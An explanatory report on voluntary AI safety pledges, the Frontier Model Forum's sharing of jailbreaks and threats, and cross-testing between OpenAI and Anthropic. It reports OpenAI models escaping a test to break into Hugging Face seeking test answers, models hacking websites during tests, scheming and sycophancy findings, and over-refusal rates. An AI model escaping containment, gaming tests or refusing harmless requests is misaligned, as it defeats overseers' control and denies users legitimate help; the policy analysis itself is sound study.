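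On 3 December, the signers and the administration agreed on the dates listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim to" have their board committees review compliance by the same day. None of these dates concerns the meetings on shared standards.

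Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had promised them before. That makes the Accord easier to keep and, by the test Downs and colleagues proposed for treaties, shallower.

The Paris Call for AI safety and security, which France announced on 9 November 2026, goes further on sharing. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports its contents from the French presidency's communiqué. The signers promised to strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, including possible losses of control over a model. They agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.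 Developers also committed to making it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their systems. However, the signers agreed only to study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

The Call has no binding deadlines or sanctions, and according to Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global*, it gives no international authority the power to order a halt. Six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, signed it. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China among those that did not sign. The Call remains open to new signers, so a company can wait to see whether the warnings are useful before promising to send any.

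### Scoring the 2023 commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the White House pledge's eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text. They then scored all sixteen signers using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, which excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

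Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, which produced 480 pairs of scores. They agreed on 363 of these, or 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. The companies' average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 percent. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, had the lowest at 13.3 percent.

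Results varied widely by subject. Companies averaged 92.2 percent on marking AI-generated audio and images, but many earned those points automatically because they made no models that generate audio or images. They averaged 34.4 percent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Most scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The next table breaks down the four indicators on sharing by whether companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, which then had six members.

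| Indicator | All 16 companies | 6 Forum members | 10 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares non-public information with other companies | 9 (56.3%) | 6 | 3 |
| Shares non-public information with governments | 2 (12.5%) | 2 | 0 |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing | 16 (100%) | 6 | 10 |
| Belongs to a forum that passes on risk information | 7 (43.8%) | 6 | 1 |
| Average over all 30 indicators | 53.3% | 74.4% | 40.7% |

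Every company earned a perfect score for belonging to a forum by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's testing body. This perfect score is the least informative. Wang and colleagues found no clear evidence that members shared information on risks there, so membership alone did not earn the point for passing such information on. By joining, the companies had kept the most firmly worded part of the promise, but fewer than half could show that they had done what the forum was for.

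Only two of the sixteen companies (12.5 percent), OpenAI and Anthropic, scored on sharing with governments, because they had signed agreements that gave the Institute direct access to their models. In May 2026, the US government signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). xAI was not among the sixteen, but if the agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft meet the study's standard, the share rises to 25 percent.

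Forum members scored 34 percentage points higher than the other companies, and a small part of that gap comes from how the study measured sharing. Companies earned the point for passing on risk information mainly by belonging to the Forum. But the indicators for passing on risk information and for sharing with other companies together account for only about 5 of the 34 percentage points. Most of the gap comes from other subjects, such as testing models and publishing the results.

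A high score shows that a company has published evidence, not that it has shared the most. A zero means the researchers did not find sufficient public documentation. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may be unable to reveal what it told a rival or a government in confidence. A company that privately warned every competitor about a new jailbreak would score nothing for it. Yes-or-no indicators also don't measure how much a company shared or how useful it was, so a blog post describing a modest exchange could earn full marks.

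The study also cannot show that the pledge changed anyone's behaviour, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for comparable companies that did not sign. The seven original signers averaged 69.0 percent, compared with 44.6 percent for the eight that joined in September, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the early signers' business better. Forum members may likewise have had larger safety teams and more to report before they joined. Downs and colleagues found the same selection problem in treaties.

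The founding of the Forum is perhaps the best candidate for a real effect of the White House pledge. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it five days after they promised the White House to establish or join such a body. But they had discussed the wording of that promise with the White House, and they may have agreed to the clause because they were already setting up the Forum. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to know what the companies had planned before the talks began.

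### Two promises that shrank

OpenAI made its most specific safety promise on its own, outside any joint pledge. In July 2023, it set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, and promised this work 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years. Any chips the team used would be unavailable for training or running products.

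The 20 percent pledge was based on OpenAI's computing power in 2023. If that computing power later grew fourfold, the promised amount would be only 5 percent of the new total. The announcement also did not make clear how much the team would get each year, and OpenAI did not commit to reporting what it had spent.

The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024, its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised share of computing power and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more processors.

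OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups. That August, Sam Altman restated the promise as at least 20 percent of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company, and OpenAI told US senators that this had always been the intention. The restated promise is much easier to keep, because "safety efforts" can include stopping a chatbot from giving harmful answers, which OpenAI has to do anyway to sell it, while the 2023 announcement concerned research not tied to a product. Altman gave no figures that would let outsiders check either version. OpenAI's top score in the White House study covers the same period, but the study was not designed to detect a broken promise of this kind.

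Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. The company openly removed this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also argued that one company could not achieve some of the strongest protections, especially against theft by states, without government help.

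The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces the old commitment with regular public reports on risk and a published list of safety goals. Outsiders can read more about the company's risks and goals, but the company has more freedom to continue development. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on transparency but warned that, without firm thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

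Other critics replied that Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. A promise to pause matters most when rivals keep going, because a company needs no promise to stop when everyone else has stopped. Anthropic's argument is partly convincing if a pause by one company would achieve nothing, as with the single developer who spends 7 on a safety test to gain 2. Its new position resembles an offer to join an agreement with a minimum participation clause, but no such agreement exists, so the offer does not yet bind any company.

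### How pledges fail

Vague wording lets a company decide for itself what counts as keeping a pledge. Meta, for instance, counted publishing information about its models' capabilities and limits as fulfilling the White House commitment on sharing. Wang and colleagues gave credit for that commitment only when a company shared information beyond what it had made public. Both readings fit the phrase "work toward information sharing". The scope of a pledge can matter as much as the action it promises. In the July 2023 version, promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than any then released, so a company behind the leaders could release its best model yet without the promises applying to it. The September version closed this gap by comparing each new model with the company's own previous best.

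A pledge also needs a measure that outsiders can check. Nobody outside OpenAI could check the 20 percent figure, because they could not see the total or the team's share of it. Secrecy can cause the same problem when the government is a party. In June 2026, the White House ordered a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, and in September a group of advocacy organisations asked the president to publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects that the review process is confidential. Without the text, the public cannot tell whether a company has followed the framework.

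The Seoul text also allows a company to revise its pledges on its own, as long as it explains the change publicly. It is reasonable to let companies adopt better tests in a field where testing methods go out of date within months, but the same clause lets a company revise a promise because it is too expensive to keep.

A company that keeps its pledges may still gain little protection if its rivals have made different ones. Anthropic and OpenAI signed all four joint pledges, while Google and Meta signed only the first three. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft did not sign the Accord, although its chief executive attended the White House meeting. No pledge makes a company's duties depend on what the others do, so sending an early warning under the Paris Call does not entitle OpenAI to one from Google.

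Finally, the government that received the promise may lose interest or leave office. In 2023, the Biden administration promised to keep reminding companies of their responsibilities. The next administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but left the companies' commitments in place, even though the officials who had negotiated them were gone. Governments have also let their own promises lapse. In Seoul, they agreed to identify thresholds for severe risk and to aim for proposals before the summit in France. According to Transformer's *Leaked*, a January 2025 draft of that summit's statement did not mention thresholds.

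### What speaks for them

Pledges are quicker than legislation. The companies that signed in 2023 promised to start immediately, and the Accord had a list of dates about nine weeks after it was signed. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, but its duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, after several more generations of frontier models had appeared.

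Public pledges also let companies try different methods before a legislature requires one. In the White House study, at least one company satisfied each of the 30 indicators except the one on helping citizens understand the technology. Lawmakers who want to require almost any of these practices can therefore look at a company that has documented it, and its rivals will find it harder to argue that disclosure is impossible.

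Some pledges have led to firmer arrangements. When the US AI Safety Institute signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, NIST, the standards agency that housed it, described the evaluations as building on the voluntary commitments. This is the clearest case of a sharing promise leading to access, but it is modest evidence that the pledges made a difference, since the two companies might have agreed to the tests anyway.

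Turning pledges into law has been slower. The 2023 announcement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*, describes the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Three years later, the Accord suggests only that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time. Critics suspect that pledges can replace regulation instead of preparing for it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told AP that reducing the harms requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had no objection to the contents of the Paris Call but argued in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that it would fail without regulators to follow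 it up.

A public promise can still create some legal risk. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It has used this power against companies that broke privacy promises. In 2011, for example, it charged Facebook with telling users they could keep information private and then allowing it to become public. A developer that advertised a safety practice it did not follow could face a similar case.

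Most of the promises on sharing would be hard to use in such a case. It is difficult to prove that a company did not "work toward" a goal, and few customers choose a chatbot because its maker exchanges attack reports with rivals. A company that announces a change of policy, as Anthropic did, is also in a stronger legal position than one that keeps advertising the old policy. The Accord's promises with dates would be easier to use. If a company announces in January that it has hired an outside auditor, the statement is either true or false. But the more a precise promise exposes a company to legal claims, the more reason its lawyers have to ask for weaker wording, such as the "will aim to" that the signers accepted for their board reviews.

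## Pooling threat reports and test material

The companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 gave it the task of building a trusted way to exchange information about AI risks. In March 2025, all its members signed an agreement on what information they could exchange and how recipients could use it. Unlike the joint pledges to governments, this agreement came with a working channel for exchanging information.

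### How the Forum's agreement works

Only the six members of the Frontier Model Forum can take part in its information-sharing agreement: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This leaves out xAI, Mistral and every Chinese developer. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes about a year of preparation, in which the members' experts and lawyers defined the scope and worked out legal protections. The Forum also tried smaller exchanges, helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on threats it had found.

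The agreement covers three categories of information, and they differ in how much they expose the company that sends them.

| Category | Examples | What a report reveals about the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks; data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in training data | Where its safeguards fail |
| Threats | Attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave | Often little more than that someone attacked it |
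| Capabilities of concern | Help with weapons, cyberattacks, acting without human direction | What its models can do, perhaps before release |

If one member's testers find prompts that get its model to help with a biological weapon, the company may send them to other members through the Forum's confidential channel. The prompts are meant for the teams that build defences against that risk. Those teams can try the prompts on their own models, fix any model that fails and add the attack to their tests.

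The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine purposes for which recipients may use shared information. These include detecting threats, improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents, all for safety or security. If a company learns from a rival's report how to make a model better at hacking, it may use the information to test for that skill but not to build a better product. This limit would be hard to enforce, because an engineer who has read the report will still know what it said when working on products.

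The known duties therefore fall on the companies that receive information. The Forum says the agreement "enables" members to share, and it has described no duty to send anything, let alone a deadline, so as far as outsiders can tell, a member that never submits a report complies fully. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), given to a committee of the US Congress by the Forum's executive director, calls the agreement a "voluntary information sharing side agreement".

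### Results without figures

The Frontier Model Forum published its first progress report in February 2026. According to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the channel to develop datasets for testing models and documents on good practice, both dealing with dual-use prompts, which are questions about biology or cybersecurity that could come from a researcher or an attacker. The Forum planned a trial with companies outside its membership, and in May it was still working on that expansion.

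In May, the Frontier Model Forum also said the exchange had led to concrete safety improvements at member firms, but it did not describe any. It has not published how many reports members sent, how soon they sent them or which members contributed. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs on subjects from biosafety to the security of AI agents, but does not include the agreement's text or any statistics on its use.

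Counting each member's submissions would not be enough to reveal withholding, because a company could send a thousand trivial prompts and keep back a serious one. Meserole told Congress that such channels should focus on "signal rather than volume". More useful figures would be the number of serious flaws each member reported, the days between finding and reporting each flaw, and the days until the other members fixed it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) asks the Forum to reveal how much members use the channel and calls for an independent body to publish the frequency, severity and repair time of jailbreaks for each model.

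Even those figures would leave out flaws a company knew about but never reported. To find them, an auditor would have to compare the pool with a second record, such as the company's internal log or the reports it receives from outside researchers. If outsiders told a member about 40 serious jailbreaks in a year and only 10 of them reached the pool, the member shared a quarter of them. In the repeated game between two developers, with a sharing cost of 6 and a weight of 0.8 on the next round, partners had to notice withholding at least 37.5 percent of the time. An auditor who inspected each member's log in a random 40 percent of rounds would notice it often enough if the logs were complete.

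Members would also have to agree on which flaws are serious. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade jailbreaks by their own, often unpublished, rules and have a reason to grade them low. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic proposed a scale for cyber jailbreaks that adds up scores on four points:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
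- how easily someone can turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker can find it

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. In November, the Forum released the first version of a common framework. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to the scoring system for flaws in ordinary software. Kumari notes in *Explained* that the framework, too, deals with attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards.

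Anthropic's last criterion, ease of discovery, would be a problem if a pool used the scale to decide what members must send. A jailbreak that only a trusted tester knows scores 0, while one that is already public gets the full score. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but other members are less likely to know about the secret jailbreak, so a report of it may be more valuable.

Outsiders lack figures on sharing, but they can check whether known defences have spread. In July 2026, the safety nonprofit FAR.AI attacked four developers' models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while FAR.AI broke xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences other developers already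 use.

xAI is outside the pool, but Google had belonged to it for sixteen months. The result therefore suggests that membership doesn't guarantee similar protection. It isn't proof of withholding, however. Gemini 3.1 dates from the beginning of the year, and a newer Google model might have done better. A company can also know about a defence and decide against it, for instance because it blocks too many harmless questions.

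### Outside threats and one's own failures

The best-documented use of the channel concerns competitors. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese developers. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, OpenAI and Anthropic sought this cooperation despite well-known tensions between their chief executives.

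The Frontier Model Forum treats unauthorised distillation as a safety problem. Its *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) argues that the copier can obtain a model's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole added that if the copier then releases the new model openly, anyone can misuse it. LawAI, a legal research group, questions the common assumption that distillation is theft. Stopping unauthorised distillation also protects the members' sales, and the same list of suspicious accounts serves both purposes.

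This commercial interest can make sharing worthwhile for a developer even if it receives nothing in return. Suppose developer A spends 1 to send B a list of accounts that seem to be copying A's model. If B blocks them too, the copier ends up with a weaker product and A keeps customers worth 3. A's net cost, c, is then 1 − 3 = −2, which is a gain. A would gain less if it were the only one to block the accounts, because the copier could move to B's model.

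A may be more reluctant to share a jailbreak in its own safeguards, because it may gain too little from B's repair to make up for the exposure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of liability could deter developers from documenting risks at all, because the record might help prove negligence. Developers also like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them another reason not to disclose a successful attack.

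Sharing information about outsiders also carries risks. A list of suspicious accounts may reveal who a company's customers are, and it shows that some copying got past the company's defences. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law lets companies share about security, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. Political conditions, however, favoured sharing. In the same month as the Bloomberg report, the White House issued a memorandum against "industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation from China. Companies faced no comparable pressure to tell one another about their own mistakes.

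The way companies treat outside researchers can keep information about the companies' own failures from reaching people who could act on it. OpenAI and Anthropic pay people who find jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but the researchers must sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's terms forbid them to discuss even repaired flaws without its consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second developer whose model has the same flaw. If the terms forbid this, the second developer depends on the first to pass on the warning. Other companies offer researchers less. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

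Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks is much more open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement and can also report it to other affected companies. Anthropic set up the programme after the US government suspended access to Fable 5, reportedly over its cyber capabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure, rather than the severity of the risk, explains why the company is more open about cyberattacks than about weapons.

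They would move the decision to a neutral clearinghouse that takes in jailbreak reports, grades them and warns every affected developer at once. The researcher could publish after a limited period for repairs. A coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University has done this kind of work for ordinary software security since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws to the same centre. A clearinghouse prevents the first company from withholding an outsider's discovery, but the company can still withhold flaws that its own staff find.

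### How word of the Hugging Face incident spread

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. The dates are public, so readers can trace how a warning about a serious failure spread.

| Date | What people learned | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face; nobody there knew which model it used | Hugging Face's public notice |
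| 20 July | OpenAI's models were probably responsible | OpenAI's direct message to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The public, including other developers, learned of OpenAI's role | OpenAI's blog |
| 28 July | More details of the break-in | Hugging Face's report and an update from OpenAI |

For five days, other developers knew from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an AI agent had carried out the attack, but no public information showed that it came from a rival's test. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still could not name the model. Part of the delay arose because OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended, so no sharing agreement could have led it to warn others before then. OpenAI later acknowledged that some earlier signals could have triggered a faster response.

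OpenAI told the public within a day of making the connection, but its first account was brief and outsiders asked for more. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, calling for a detailed transcript. He wanted to know whether the top-level agent had known about the hacking or whether its subagents had drifted from its aims. A developer would need such details to look for the same problem in its own models. Hugging Face supplied some of them four days later in a 23-page report, to which OpenAI contributed (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI later gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference and published a technical report.

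Schulman's questions aren't evidence of what Forum members knew, because Thinking Machines isn't a member. The incident seems to fit the Forum's "capabilities of concern" category, which includes cyberattacks and autonomous action. OpenAI could have used the channel to brief the other five members before or after its blog post. All the exchanges that outsiders can trace took place in public or directly between the two companies.

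Hugging Face was outside the pool as well, so a warning sent only to members would not have reached the company that needed it most. Hugging Face's public notice also changed OpenAI's incentives. After 16 July, OpenAI could no longer keep the break-in secret, and it would have looked worse if someone else had identified its models. A similar escape that harmed nobody outside the company would not create the same pressure to disclose, although other developers could learn just as much from it.

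Anthropic soon disclosed another case, in which its models had broken into a real website during a test, and OpenAI disclosed a very similar one a week later. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, the companies and their outside testers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests with internet access. OpenAI and Irregular, the tester in its case, then began work on a paper about containing models during tests. A pool of near-miss reports might have revealed the shared weakness earlier.

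### Open tools and secret questions

Software for running tests is much easier to share than reports of failures. In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free program that gives a model a set of tasks, records its attempts and scores them. Evaluators at different organisations can use it to run the same test in the same way. In Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, one AI model plays a user and invents situations for the model under test, and another scores the conversations for behaviour such as deception.

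Giving away such a program reveals little about the weaknesses of the giver's models. In return, outsiders find errors in the code, and the giver can more easily compare its own results with those of other developers. The risk is that developers tune their models to the published scenarios or to the tendencies of the scoring model. Users can counter this by writing new scenarios and changing the scoring model, and keep the rest of the program.

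A benchmark with fixed questions is harder to renew, and it can lose its value simply because models improve. Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a public test of hacking skills, and Meserole warned that many public cyber benchmarks no longer distinguish well between models. Contamination also produces high scores, because the model has already seen the questions or can look up the answers.

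The size of the error is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose a model can solve a share p of the questions by itself and has memorised the answers to a share m. If the memorised questions are no easier or harder than the rest, its score is

s = m + (1 − m)p.

With p = 0.4 and m = 0.25, the model scores 0.55 although its real ability is 0.4. An evaluator who sees only the 0.55 can't tell whether the score is inflated. But if the evaluator writes new questions of the same difficulty, the model scores 0.4 on them, and the evaluator can calculate the contamination from the gap as m = (0.55 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.25.

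In a test of dangerous skills, this error makes a model look more dangerous than it is. The error is worse in a test of safeguards, because a model that has learned to refuse the listed prompts looks safer than it is and may still answer a slightly reworded request. The Forum's pool has this problem because its rules let members use shared information both to train safer models and to test them. Once a company has trained a model on a jailbreak collection, it can no longer learn much from that collection about how the model will handle new attacks. Members would need to keep part of each collection out of training and agree on which part.

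The most common remedy is to keep the questions private. The security company Gray Swan writes its own tests and publishes only the results. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an attack seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4 percent chance of success per attempt against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Readers can compare the models, but they can't check the quality of the questions.

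Secrecy also weakens as more organisations hold a copy. If each holder independently has a 5 percent chance per year of letting the questions slip into training data, the chance that at least one of six holders does so in a given year is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. This is a reason to have a neutral keeper run the test for everyone rather than give every member the file. The keeper also needs good security, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get test solutions.

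The industry consortium MLCommons already acts as a common tester. It has measured how well 39 models resist jailbreaks and found that none was as safe under attack as in ordinary use. Its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports these results without naming the models, which spares the weaker companies embarrassment but keeps customers and regulators from learning which models need repair.

Even a careful keeper has to replace test questions from time to time. If it replaces the oldest quarter each year, no question stays in use for more than four years, and the remaining three quarters can be used to compare one year's models with the next year's. Developers can then train on the retired questions. The expense is in writing new ones, which for biological weapons or advanced hacking requires experts who are already in short supply.

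## Giving rivals and outside testers access to models

A threat report can contain only what its sender has found and is willing to reveal. A developer that lets others test its model gives up some control over what is revealed, because testers may find flaws that the developer missed or would have kept quiet about. Rivals have the skills to do this testing, but they also have commercial reasons to misuse the access. Outside evaluators are less of a threat to the business, but there are too few of them.

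### The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already public. The testers used the same interface as paying software developers, but each company relaxed some of the filters around its own models so that the filters would not block the tests.

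Even this simple arrangement gave the two companies unequal access. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, explain that Anthropic could not use tests that depend on a model's private reasoning, the text it writes before answering. But OpenAI's report quotes passages of Claude's reasoning. To avoid major misunderstandings, the companies exchanged results before publishing their reports on 27 August.

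Anthropic mainly used an agent built on Claude that played users and invented difficult situations. The scores for helping with misuse came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and 250 longer ones. Another copy of Claude did the scoring, usually without being told which model it was judging.

None of the models was badly misaligned, and o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's own models on most of the tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, giving simulated users detailed help with bombs, drugs and planning terrorist attacks, often after a simple direct request. Every model except o3 had some problem with sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. But o3 refused harmless requests most often, in about 4 percent of the agent's extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.

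OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions, while the two OpenAI models answered more often and made more mistakes. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest overall rates of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims.

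These results are more useful as lists of problems than as a ranking, because each company's tests suited its own models. Anthropic ran most of its tests in a text-only setup designed for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with the tools in about 6 percent of all conversations, and o3-pro failed to run in the setup at all. In one test, OpenAI attacked Claude by replaying conversations that people had developed against OpenAI's models. Claude did well, but attacks developed against Claude might have exposed other weaknesses.

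OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found largely matched problems it was already working on. It valued the unusual scenarios, such as those about whistleblowing, and thought standard testing tools would make another round easier. Anthropic learned about limitations in its own models and improved its tests. But it expected close coordination with rivals to remain a small part of its safety testing, because the logistics were demanding and its staff did not know the other company's models well. It saw more promise in publishing test materials that any developer could run.

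The exercise therefore shows that rivals can test each other, but it is weaker evidence that they find dangers unknown to the host. It also came too late to affect a launch. By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic Claude Opus 4.1.

### When a safety test is also market research

Between the tests and the reports, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to reverse-engineer its models or use them to develop competing products. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, Anthropic objected that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before GPT-5 launched. OpenAI had also connected Claude to its internal tools and compared Claude with its own models. OpenAI called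 the decision disappointing and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's interface.

Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but it did not say whether OpenAI would qualify. The exception is hard to apply because the same test can help with both evaluating safety and improving a competing product. OpenAI compared the models on coding and creative writing, and on how they handled requests about self-harm, defamation and child sexual abuse material. An engineer who sees that Claude handles a question about self-harm better than GPT-5 learns something useful for both purposes.

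The companies ran their cross-tests while commercial tension between them was growing. In June, the month the tests began, Anthropic also withdrew most Claude access from the programming tool Windsurf after reports that OpenAI planned to buy it. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". A separate testing contract could have named the staff, accounts and purposes that the safety exception covered, so that a dispute over product research would not put the tests at risk.

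### The contract that the two companies abandoned

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic came close to signing a legally binding agreement to look for flaws and dangers in each other's models. *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, summarises a September report by The Information, an American technology publication. The companies and their lawyers had discussed the agreement earlier in the year. Each company would get access to the models the other already sold, but not to unreleased ones, and both would promise not to keep the other's data.

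Some news outlets described the talks as ongoing, including Mint and Rai (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*. But the original article, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, has a headline in the past tense and suggests that OpenAI could return to the idea as it rethinks its approach to safety. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes a podcast's summary that the companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons" after it reached the contract stage.

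Ehsan, who writes for an investment site, suggests distillation, trade secrets and liability as obstacles. This is conjecture, since Ehsan cites nobody who took part in the talks.

Distillation seems the weakest explanation. Anyone with a customer account can already attempt it, and testers would have had to break the promise not to keep data. The risk would be greater if the companies relaxed their filters again, because testers would then see answers that customers cannot get.

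Trade secrets are a more plausible concern. Leaving out unreleased models would have protected each company's plans, but a rival that tests a model systematically still learns where its safeguards fail. The promise not to keep data would also have helped, although engineers remember what they find. That promise might have weakened the tests, because a tester that has to delete the model's answers cannot recheck its findings or prove what it warned about.

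A written warning from a rival could be damaging evidence in court. Elon Musk, who proposed a similar scheme at a conference, said a company's liability would be "enormous" if it released a model after a rival had warned about it. Suppose a company suspects a flaw that has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident. If the accident happened, a court would order the company to pay 500 in damages, or 1,500 if it had ignored a written warning. Repairing the flaw costs 8. Without the warning, the company expects to lose 5 and leaves the flaw alone. With the warning, it expects to lose 15, so it pays for the repair. The warning may prevent an accident, but it raises the company's expected cost from 5 to 8, which gives its lawyers a reason to avoid receiving one.

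Musk's example concerns an unreleased model, and the proposed contract covered only released ones. But a company that kept selling a model after a warning could face a similar claim. Both companies accepted that risk in 2025, when they let a rival publish critical findings about models they were still selling. Ehsan argues that cross-testing will not last unless it is compulsory, because a company that volunteers builds a record of warnings that its competitors avoid.

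### Government testers in Britain and the United States

Governments are less likely than rivals to copy a model for profit. In June 2023, British prime minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the UK "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, governments and leading companies backed testing before release, and Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) to run the tests. But the promises set no dates and did not define access. In April 2024, Politico reported that the institute still could not test most of the leading companies' new models before release.

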